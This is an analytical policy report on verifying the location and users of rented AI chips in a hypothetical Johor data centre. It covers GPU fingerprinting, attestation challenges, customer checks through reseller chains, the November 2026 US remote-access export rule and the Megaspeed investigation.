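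Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a version for data-centre chips. Their program makes all of a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records it as a fingerprint. A random number, the seed, sets which part of each unit joins the race and how long it waits, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. Before the chips are sold, the verifier would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Later it would send one of those seeds and compare the answer with its records. It would use each seed only once, so that nobody could reuse a stored answer.

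They ran the program on 24 rented H200s with two seeds, ten times per seed, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. With a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). With the better match of two runs, they identified it every time (98.5 to 100).

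These are good results for a first test, but it covered only 24 chips. At the same 1.2 percent error rate, about 18 of the reseller's 1,536 GPUs would be wrongly identified. The rate might well be higher, because each fingerprint could be confused with 64 times as many chips. All 24 chips were also already on record, so the test measured how well the program picks the right chip from a list. An inspector would also need it to recognise a substitute that isn't on the list.

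Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to test more chips and seeds, and to check whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts or temperature changes. The hardest condition to establish is that nobody can calculate a chip's fingerprint quickly enough without having the chip.

The program's long running time also makes it hard to combine with signal timing. An owner who made it run 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, more than the 22 milliseconds a signal needs to travel from mainland China to Singapore and back.

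Recording the fingerprints would also take time. A new seed each day for five years requires 1,825 seeds, and running each seed eight times would take almost 12 hours of computing per chip before it leaves the factory. The H100s in Johor left the factory without this record. An inspector could record their fingerprints now, but only after confirming by other means that they are the right chips.

### Topology certificates

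Alpay and Alpay designed their method for tenants whose provider offers no attestation. The tenant's program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory, and the resulting map of delays serves as the chip's fingerprint. The program then summarises the map and network measurements in a small file, the topology certificate, which someone else can check without a GPU.

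The tests covered five rented GPUs, each a different model. One of them, an RTX 5090, ran at full load for six hours while the program recorded 358 maps. The typical variation in a unit's delay was 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025 percent of the average delay, and every map was almost perfectly correlated with the first. The maps were therefore very stable under load, though six hours is short compared with the years a chip stays in service.

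The program also told the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. This is much easier than the task Tee and Happel set themselves, because the two are different products. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that they did not test two chips of the same model and rely on earlier research for the claim that such chips can be told apart. In Johor, the more likely problem would be an operator replacing one H100 with another.

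The method looks more useful for catching a provider that bills for an expensive model and supplies a cheaper one. The B200 consists of two joined chips, and the program found that its 148 processing units fell into two groups of 74, which took 30 extra cycles to reach memory on the other side. The H200's units fell into two groups of 66, and the older V100 showed no division. A provider could change the model name on the tenant's screen, but imitating these delays would be much harder.

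To show location, the certificate includes signal timings, which placed a network port on the server within 44 km of the B200's claimed site. But the fingerprint came from the GPU, and putting both in one file doesn't prove that the GPU was in that server.

An auditor should also ask who ran the program. A tenant that runs it can trust the result as far as it trusts its own measurements. Someone who only receives the certificate can check that nobody has altered the summary since it was issued, but a dishonest sender could have invented the measurements. Alpay and Alpay say that the certificate doesn't prove the firmware is genuine, that a provider can refuse to run the program, and that attestation is stronger where it is available.

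### Challenging all 1,536 GPUs at once

Attestation can expose an operator who passes off 64 chips as 128. Suppose an auditor acts for the reseller, and the GPUs are running in confidential virtual machines. At a time the operator can't predict, the auditor sends a different random number to each of the 1,536 GPUs and allows one minute for the replies. It then checks the signatures and counts the distinct chips that replied.

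If 1,536 valid reports come from only 1,472 different chips, 64 of the claimed GPUs are duplicates, which is eight servers' worth. The duplicates might instead show up as missing replies, because the operator might not manage to move each chip from one virtual machine to another within the minute. A few missing replies would be normal. If 2 percent of chips fail each year and each repair takes two weeks, one or two of the 1,536 will be out of service at any moment, far fewer than 64.

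The challenges have to be simultaneous because providers move customers between machines for good reasons. If the same chip answered for one tenant in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the provider could say that it had reassigned the chip in between. The provider can't use that explanation if the chip answers for both within the same minute.

The auditor should compare GPU identities rather than server identities, because the two tenants in Johor may share a server. Their virtual machines could then correctly report the same main processor while using different GPUs. Rezabek and colleagues note that virtual machines on one server may also share a security-chip key. They suggest a public registry of these keys to help verifiers detect duplicates.

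For tenants already using confidential virtual machines, the challenge costs almost nothing. Running Tee and Happel's program twice on every GPU would use about 2.5 chip-hours, or about $6 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The main cost falls on tenants who don't use confidential virtual machines, because a GPU has to restart before it can enter confidential mode. If a tenant training a model on 500 GPUs lost an hour of work, that would cost about $1,250. Some tenants may also be unable to switch. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the eight-GPU server could give a confidential virtual machine only one GPU, whereas large training runs need many GPUs working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes multi-GPU support on the newer chips.

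The auditor could give each GPU that lacks attestation a different calculation that takes a minute at full speed. A chip doing the work of two would need about two minutes. The test would use about 26 chip-hours, worth $64, but would show only that enough computing power exists somewhere.

The operator could also pass the attestation check by using 64 of the 512 GPUs it kept for itself to fill the gaps for a minute. All 1,536 reports would then come from different, genuine chips. The auditor can prevent this by challenging all 2,048 GPUs at the same time and comparing the replies with the maker's list of chips in the 256 servers. The table shows what each version of the check would catch.

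| What the operator does | Challenge to the 1,536 | Challenge to all 2,048, with the maker's list |
|---|---|---|
| Lets one chip answer for two | Caught | Caught |
| Fills gaps from its own 512 | Missed | Caught |
| Fills gaps with another company's chips | Missed | Caught |
| Forwards challenges to listed chips in another country | Missed | Missed without signal timing |
| Answers with keys copied from absent chips | Missed | Missed without reliable fingerprints |
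| Runs other chips that it has not declared | Missed | Missed |

Neither version would identify the tenants, because a GPU signs the same report whoever is using it.

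## Identifying the user behind a chain of resellers

A GPU works the same way for every user, so evidence of who is using it has to come from the firms that rent it out. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a firm collects and tests evidence of who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. Banks have done these checks for decades, and since November 2026 US export rules have pushed data centres in other countries to do them too.

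Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers can act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. A provider can secure the systems it hosts, keep records, verify what its customers are doing, and enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them. The argument works best for a large provider that deals directly with developers. A provider that sells through resellers can still keep records and switch off machines, but it may not know who is using them.

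### Checking a direct customer

Suppose one of the two tenants in Johor had asked the operator directly for 500 H100s for a year, a contract worth about $11 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The operator would first check the tenant's identity by getting its incorporation record from the company register rather than from the tenant, and by confirming that the signer works for the tenant and has authority to sign. On-demand customers often give only an email address and a payment card, which may be enough to rent one chip for an afternoon but not 500 for a year.

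The operator would then trace the tenant's owners through company registers to the ultimate parent. It should also make the tenant name its parent in writing. A tenant can lie, but a false statement gives the operator grounds to end the contract and prosecutors evidence of intent.

Next, the operator asks what the chips are for and compares the answer with the order. A start-up that wants to run a shopping assistant for Malaysian customers probably doesn't need 500 chips with fast links between the servers, which is what a company would order to train a large model. The comparison is weak evidence, since the same chips can train models and run them, but the operator can test the customer's answer later.

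Payment is harder to disguise, because someone has to supply the money. If a third company pays the tenant's invoices, the operator should ask why. An operator that dealt directly with two tenants might notice that the same company was paying for both.

Once a tenant starts using the chips, the operator can compare its pattern of use with its stated purpose without reading its code or data. The operator can see how many chips are busy, where people log in from and which machines exchange data. If two tenants' chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, they are probably all working on the same training run. Login addresses are less reliable because a tenant can route its connection through another country.

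These checks go out of date. A Chinese group could buy the tenant a week after the operator finishes checking it. The operator should therefore repeat the checks at every renewal and whenever the tenant asks for many more chips, and the contract should require the tenant to report any change of owner.

### When the customer is itself a reseller

In the actual chain, the operator's customer is the reseller, which could pass all of these checks. It is a real company with known owners, its purpose is resale, and it pays its bills from its own account. The operator could repeat the checks every month and still learn nothing about the two tenants.

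The operator's only remaining evidence would be how the chips are used, which it can observe because it runs the machines. It could notice two groups of 500 chips exchanging data. But if the tenants worked on separate jobs, it would see only that a reseller's chips were busy.

The operator could forbid resale, but resellers fill machines that might otherwise sit idle. It could demand the tenants' names, but the reseller would probably resist, because the operator also sells access and could offer the tenants a lower price. The operator is more likely to accept a promise that the reseller will check its own tenants. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit resale and use by companies from restricted countries, backed by rights to audit, suspend and terminate. If an operator allows resale, the audit right matters most, because without it the operator may never learn that the reseller has broken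 its promise.

Each further resale also needs its own contract with the same terms. If one tenant rented out 100 of its 500 chips, the operator would depend on checks by a company it had never heard of.

### How banks deal with other banks' customers

Banks have the same problem when they serve other banks. A bank in Kazakhstan, for example, can make dollar payments for its customers through an account at a bank in New York, called a correspondent account. The New York bank knows the Kazakh bank, called the respondent, but not the respondent's customers. The respondent may also let other banks use the account, which bankers call nesting.

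US law does not make the New York bank identify all those customers. Under the Patriot Act of 2001 and its implementing rules, the bank must assess how risky the respondent is and may not open an account for a shell bank, one with no physical presence anywhere. For some high-risk respondents, it must also find out whether other foreign banks are using the account and take reasonable steps to identify them. US authorities can demand the respondent's own records of the account. If the respondent neither complies nor contests the demand in court, the authorities can order the New York bank to close the account within ten business days.

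International standards are stricter for "payable-through" accounts, which the respondent's customers can use directly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, expects the correspondent to make sure that the respondent has checked these customers and can supply the information on request. Rented compute is closer to these accounts, because the reseller's tenants log in directly to the operator's machines. By the same standard, the operator in Johor should make sure that the reseller keeps a file on every tenant and ask to see a few, but it wouldn't need to keep its own.

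Unlike a computing job, a cross-border bank payment also normally carries the names of the payer and the recipient, so the New York bank can check both against sanctions lists even if it has never dealt with either. A reseller could similarly label each group of chips with a code for the tenant's ultimate parent. The operator in Johor would then see the same code on 1,000 chips without learning the parent's name, so the reseller wouldn't have to reveal its customers to a competitor. An independent registry would have to assign the codes, because a dishonest reseller could give the two tenants different ones.

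These safeguards have failed when respondents lied. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, partly by leaving the clients' names out of payment messages. Danske Bank pleaded guilty in 2022 to deceiving US banks about the controls at its Estonian branch, through which foreign clients had moved about €200 billion. A compute reseller usually lacks the licence and government supervision that both banks had, so the operator has less reason to trust its answers.

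Strict checks also drove some banks out of correspondent banking. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, partly because checking some respondent banks cost more than their business brought in. Small resellers and honest customers in countries with poor company registers could lose their suppliers for the same reason.

### From the first proposals to a rule

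In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a KYC scheme for companies that sell very large amounts of compute. That October, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened controls on advanced chips, including those going to third countries for Chinese-headquartered companies. In January 2024, BIS published a draft rule that would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers that trained certain powerful AI models. BIS does not appear to have finalised it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. BIS had meanwhile made customer checks a condition of some sales through a January 2026 rule in the Federal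 Register, which requires certain buyers of chips in China to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, though BIS is still taking comments. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

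The main control is in a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, 744.24, which concerns data centres that serve companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo ("covered companies"). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), no licence exceptions apply. BIS will decide applications case by case.

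The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, and National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s would also exceed it. It is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a licence. BIS guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The 256 servers in Johor would draw only about 2.6 megawatts at full load, well below that level, but the new threshold could cover them.

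#### Access "to or for" a covered company

The BIS rule covers compute provided "to or for" a covered company, directly or indirectly, so it can apply even if the company never logs in itself. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS includes cases in which a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a covered company, takes part in the training, or provides models to that company.

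The last of these could be very hard to measure. If a Singapore developer rents 5,000 chips and one of its hundred clients is Chinese, an operator could reasonably count all 5,000 chips, the few that serve the Chinese client, or a number in between.

#### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. The 12 million TPP limit applies across "linked data centres", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes as facilities on a physical or digital network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If the operator ran a second site in Singapore as part of the same pool, it would have to count both.

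A Chinese parent could still rent from ten unconnected operators. With 700 H100s at each, no operator would exceed 11.1 million TPP, but the parent would have 7,000 chips totaling about 111 million TPP. The chips would be less useful for a single large training run because they would be far apart, but they could run finished models well. No operator could discover the total from its own records, so an authority would have to compare all their customer lists, as Tricolor's lenders should have compared their lists of cars.

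#### A change of use after export

A supplier may have sold the chips lawfully to a data centre that had no covered customers at the time. If the data centre later takes on enough covered customers to exceed the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain the licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this duty applies even to a company that took no part in the original export. The rule still covers the chips if they are built into a foreign-made server.

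Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn recipients about this (Jones Day; Legal 500, *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026). A reseller receives no hardware, so it may never see the warning unless the operator passes it on.

#### Presumed knowledge

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The November rule also requires a supplier to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

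The word "unable" matters for reseller chains because an honest operator that never learned its tenants' names is treated the same as a dishonest one that hides them. Neither can buy more chips until the supplier is satisfied. However, the presumption gives the supplier leverage only when the operator wants more chips. The operator in Johor already has its 2,048 chips and may not want more for years.

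BIS can also act on its own information. WilmerHale notes that BIS can write to individual companies to tell them they need a licence for particular customers or destinations. If BIS learned that the two tenants had a Chinese parent, it could send the operator such a letter, and the operator would then find it very difficult to claim ignorance.

#### Existing customers and recommender systems

A data centre that was already providing covered companies with a "significant" amount of compute must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the data centre must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. A data centre could therefore apply promptly and still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. BIS does not define "significant" here, but WilmerHale infers that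 it probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

Data centres do not need a licence for compute that covered companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products a shopper sees. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of compute and its own checks to BIS. Katten warns of an apparent contradiction in the preamble, where BIS says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

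The exception will also be difficult to police. A customer could rank products on 1,000 H100s during the day and train a language model on them at night. The operator might notice the change in network traffic, but it would probably have to inspect the software running on the chips to be sure that the customer used them only to rank products.

#### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to, or transfer them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but BIS names only the other five countries in its summary of the rule.

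A leasing company in Johor without an American parent would therefore need a licence to import another 2,048 chips, even if every tenant were Malaysian. BIS could use the application to ask about customers before it approved the shipment. It has to rely on the data centre control for chips already in the country.

### Whether the threshold counts customers together

The two tenants in Johor each rent 7.9 million TPP, or 15.8 million together. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on whether the threshold applies to one customer or to several combined. BIS's wording doesn't settle this. Its summary refers to compute for "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, but the preamble refers to compute for "an entity". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must combine the compute of separate restricted customers. Katten advises operators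 to track compute for each customer group, and Legal 500 describes the threshold as the total available to "covered entities".

| How the operator counts | The two tenants, with the same Chinese parent | Two tenants with unrelated Chinese parents |
|---|---|---|
| Each company separately | 7.9 million each, no licence | 7.9 million each, no licence |
| Each corporate group | 15.8 million, licence needed | 7.9 million each, no licence |
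| All covered companies together | 15.8 million, licence needed | 15.8 million, licence needed |

Counting each company separately is the least plausible reading, because a parent could then avoid the rule by forming another subsidiary, and BIS says it wants to prevent avoidance through restructurings and spin-offs. The word "for" also supports counting the companies together, since both tenants may be using the chips for their parent, which is itself a covered company.

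Choosing between the other two is harder. The rule is about what a data centre provides, which suggests adding together what all its covered customers rent. But a data centre with 100 unrelated Chinese customers renting ten H100s each would then need a licence, although none of them could train a frontier model. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would count all covered customers together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding as issues for companies to raise in their comments, due by 19 January 2027.

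A customer that rents 2,000 H100s on demand for one hour a day uses 83 on average, but has access to 31.7 million TPP during that hour. The threshold is for access rather than average use, so the peak is probably the safer figure to use. An operator could limit the peak by capping the number of chips that covered customers can have at any one time.

### What each firm in Johor would have to find out

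The operator most likely needs a licence for the two tenants with a common parent. The table shows that each firm would normally have little of the necessary information.

| Firm | What it already knows | What it would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Server supplier | Whom it sold the servers to | What checks the operator makes and who its covered customers are |
| Leasing company | That the operator rents out the chips | Whether the operator's customers have changed |
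| Operator | That the reseller rents 1,536 chips | Who the tenants are, who owns them and how much they rent together |
| Reseller | That two tenants rent 500 chips each | That they have the same Chinese parent |
| Each tenant | Who its parent is | That another subsidiary rents chips at the same site |
| Chinese parent | That its subsidiaries rent 1,000 chips | Whether the chips are at one site or at linked sites |

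The operator possesses the chips, so the duty to get a licence falls on it more clearly than on the reseller. But the reseller can much more easily discover the common parent. The checks BIS describes concern the data centre's customers, and the operator could argue that its only customer here is the reseller. That argument probably wouldn't excuse the operator if it had good reason to suspect who the tenants were, because the rule covers indirect access.

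If the operator discovered the connection, it could apply for a licence or have the reseller reduce the two tenants to 757 chips in total, just under 12 million TPP. The reduction would cost the reseller the rent on 243 chips, about $5.3 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. The reseller therefore has a strong reason not to look closely into its tenants' ownership, and the operator should take that into account when it relies on the reseller's checks.

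The operator should also ask the reseller to account for its other 536 chips, in case they serve a third covered company.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

Critics question whether BIS has the legal authority for the rule, since it used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces that advice to a 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation.

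BIS's best argument is that it is regulating the chips. Export law has long required licences for otherwise harmless goods intended for a prohibited use, such as a pump for a secret nuclear plant. On this view, renting a chip to a Chinese company is a use of the chip, so BIS can refuse to let a supplier send chips to a data centre that will rent them to one. The regulations also define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user, which helps BIS's case for controlling chips that have already left the United States.

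This reasoning is fairly strong for new shipments. It is weaker for a Malaysian operator that bought its chips lawfully and now accepts a different tenant, because the operator could say that it still uses the chips the same way, by renting them out. The 90-day requirement is weaker still. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

A court may not settle the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the procedures companies use to challenge other agencies' rules. The question is most likely to reach a court when BIS penalises somebody.

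### Was large-scale rental already illegal?

BIS also claims some large rentals have needed a licence since 2023. The older control required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now says this has always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of total compute. It asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

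"For" has a broader meaning than "to", and BIS never withdrew the older requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports guidance that the requirement remained in force while BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS's example in the regulation was a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating outside China, not a foreign provider with Chinese customers. Companies could also point to the 2009 and 2014 advice. National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. A company that relied on BIS's published advice would have a good defence, at least against a charge that it knowingly broke the rule.

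In Johor, the two tenants rent a combined 48.8 percent of the 2,048 chips, which is just below this limit even if BIS counts them together. Another 25 chips would put them over it. To determine whether it broke the older rule, an operator would therefore need to know exactly how many chips each tenant had at each time. It may be unable to do so if it never kept the tenants' names.

### Data centres inside the United States

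A chip in Virginia has not been exported, so the data centre control does not apply to it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, calls this a "huge loophole" in an interview with the China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. He expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Johor to Northern Virginia until the government closes the loophole. He believes the Commerce Department already has the power to close it. ChinaTalk estimates that rented capacity supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute, so much of the rule's effect could depend on this gap.

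US authorities can subpoena an American provider's records and visit its buildings without another government's consent, but the provider may never have collected its tenants' names. The draft rule of January 2024 would have required providers to identify their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. This would have given BIS a record of who was renting the chips, though it would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

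The November control applies to American companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese customer could therefore trigger the licence requirement at an American company's data centre in Malaysia but not at its data centre in Virginia.

### Cost and privacy

Checking large customers should be affordable. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a customer that rents 758 H100s around the clock pays about $16.6 million a year, so even a $50,000 investigation would cost 0.3 percent of the first year's rent. But an operator that checked only customers above the threshold would miss groups that divide their orders among subsidiaries. If it checked everyone who rented at least 50 H100s, worth about $1.1 million a year, a group would need at least 16 subsidiaries, each renting fewer than 50, to exceed the threshold unnoticed. The operator could skip customers who rent one or two chips unless payments or usage patterns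 connected them with others.

Changing contracts may cost more than checking customers' names. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to renegotiate agreements with their customers, who may then have to renegotiate with their own customers. A reseller with a three-year contract could refuse new audit rights, or ask for a lower price in exchange for accepting them.

The privacy objection is strongest for information that customers would not expect to be shared widely. An operator may have to show how it screens customers to a supplier that may compete for their business. Records about owners can include passports and home addresses, and an operator in Europe needs a lawful reason to send them to an American company. An independent auditor could inspect the files and report only whether any customer was covered and how much compute it had. BIS would have to accept such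 a report as "sufficient information", and should say whether it does.

Closely monitoring how customers use their chips could also expose trade secrets. Operators can reduce this risk by recording only the number of chips, when they were used and the volume of network traffic. But they would then learn less about what the computing was for, which would make the recommender exception even harder to police.

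### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the dispute over BIS's authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed a version in January 2026, but the bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, does not appear to have become law either. BIS therefore has to enforce the November rule under its existing authority, and opponents can cite BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that this authority is insufficient.

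## What can be verified when an intermediary is unregulated or refuses

The November rule gives BIS leverage over firms that want more American chips. The reseller in Johor owns no chips and orders none, so it could refuse to name its tenants without losing a shipment. The operator could cut the reseller off, but it would lose up to $34 million a year in revenue from 1,536 chips, at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the operator keeps the reseller as a customer, BIS has to work with records that other people hold and with what is visible from outside the building.

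### How a chain breaks

| Break | What it could look like in Johor | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to keep records | The reseller deletes its customer files after each bill | It has invoices but no names or times to go with them |
| No audit right past the first contract | The operator can audit the reseller but not the tenants | Every question about users gets the reseller's name as the answer |
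| The same capacity sold twice | The reseller rents out 1,700 chips and has 1,536 | Tenants wait for chips at busy times, and rent exceeds what 1,536 chips can earn |
| A tenant that sublets | A tenant rents 100 of its 500 chips to strangers | A company with ten employees has hundreds of users |
| A change of use after delivery | The servers leave, or get a new user, after an inspection | Power use or network traffic changes sharply soon after the visit |
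| A host country that will not compel disclosure | Officials accept the reseller's plea of confidentiality | Requests for records go unanswered, or return only public filings |

All of these signs can have innocent explanations, but an outsider can at least calculate the most the chips could earn. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 1,536 chips can earn at most $33.6 million a year. If the reseller's accounts show $40 million from renting them, it charged more than $2.50, counted other income or sold some hours twice.

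If the reseller has kept no records, the operator's logs are the best remaining evidence. They link chips to accounts, but not to the people behind those accounts. Banks faced roughly the same problem after Synapse failed. Companies delete logs on a schedule, so BIS should ask the operator to preserve them before starting a dispute with the reseller.

Logs can also miss large transfers of training data. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI company that rented servers in a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore began clamping down, the Malaysian company asked its client to register in Malaysia instead. The client brought its training data into the country on hard drives, so an operator watching for large uploads from China would not have seen any.

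A change after delivery is even harder to detect if the first inspection was genuine. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that the Chinese developer DeepSeek obtained chips through data centres abroad, which installed the servers, passed an inspection by equipment companies, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. NVIDIA called such schemes far-fetched. If the claim is true, the inspectors saw real machines, unlike the auditors in the alleged Supermicro scheme, and only a later visit or a regular location check would have revealed that the machines were gone.

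Host countries differ in which investigations they will help with. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does act against fraud, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). So an American investigator who wants Singapore's help needs evidence of a local offence, such as a false customs declaration. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because Washington has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence inside the United States.

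### Open GPU marketplaces

Several of these breaks are normal on an open marketplace. Vast.ai, an American company, lets anyone from a hobbyist with one graphics card to a data centre list machines for rent. It treats new machines as unverified, runs automated tests on features such as GPU memory, network speed and reliability, and marks those that pass as verified. It can withdraw that mark later. Data centres that document their business and hold an outside security certificate get a separate label.

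These checks protect customers from slow or unreliable machines. They do little to verify ownership, because a supplier can list machines it leases or rents from someone else. When suppliers earn money just for being connected, even confirming that their machines exist takes continual testing. In April 2024, another marketplace, io.net, had to deal with people who had connected fake GPUs to its network to collect rewards.

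A customer could assemble 760 H100s on such a marketplace from 95 servers with 40 different owners. Each owner would supply far fewer chips than the BIS threshold of 758, and only the marketplace could add up the customer's total. An authority should therefore ask the marketplace, not its suppliers, for customer records, though these may contain little more than an email address and a payment method.

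### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose owners C4ADS could not fully trace, is the best-documented case of a large intermediary that outsiders have struggled to check. In 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion of NVIDIA chips over a year, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and some of its customers are Chinese companies (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

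Bloomberg's figures, which Epoch AI quotes, are the closest thing to a public inventory count. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA visited its sites and counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained.

The gap justifies an investigation but does not show that 50,000 chips went to China. Some could have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites NVIDIA did not visit, and the two figures may refer to different dates. A proper material balance would also need records of every sale and return. NVIDIA said in 2025 that it had found no reason to think Megaspeed had diverted its products. NVIDIA's own sales records might not be enough to establish whether diversion occurred, because Megaspeed reportedly also bought from the server maker Aivres.

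Even a complete count would not have shown who was using the 86,000 GPUs that were there. The *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran chips for Alibaba. This might have been lawful at the time, although BIS now says a data centre needed a licence if a Chinese company was its main user. Former US official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the government could pursue Megaspeed on that basis. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that any chip left Malaysia.

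The US Commerce and Justice departments described their enquiries into Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Singapore police and officers from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security carried out an end-use check at the company. The departments have not said what the check found.

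Mint reports that the officials also interviewed Alice Huang, "its then CEO". But Khaleej Times, citing media reports, says Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023. Company filings list only two officers, both Singapore citizens. Either one account is wrong or the filings did not show who was running the company.

As of the November statement, US authorities had disclosed no charges. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and BIS has put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts the company's purchases but does not establish that it committed a crime. Singapore is investigating whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia. Malaysian customs officers are checking whether any of Speedmatrix's chips left the country. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea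 cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix the export permit that companies have needed since July 2025. Any American AI chips it sent abroad after that date would therefore have left illegally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### Trade records and tenders

Two governments normally record the same shipment, so an outsider can compare their figures without asking the companies involved. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises one such comparison, published in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

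Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Chinese figure is probably the more accurate one, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China and importers there have less to hide. But two countries' figures for the same trade seldom match. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and China may record a server as a Malaysian import when it travelled through Singapore. Freight cannot explain a sixfold difference, though routing might explain some of it.

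False destinations make the comparison harder. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging the illegal export of 130 servers with B300 chips and declaring Japan as the destination; 74 of the servers reached China (Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs could be*). An analyst who compared only Taiwan's and China's figures would miss these servers. They might appear as a difference between Taiwan's reported exports to Japan and Japan's reported imports from Taiwan.

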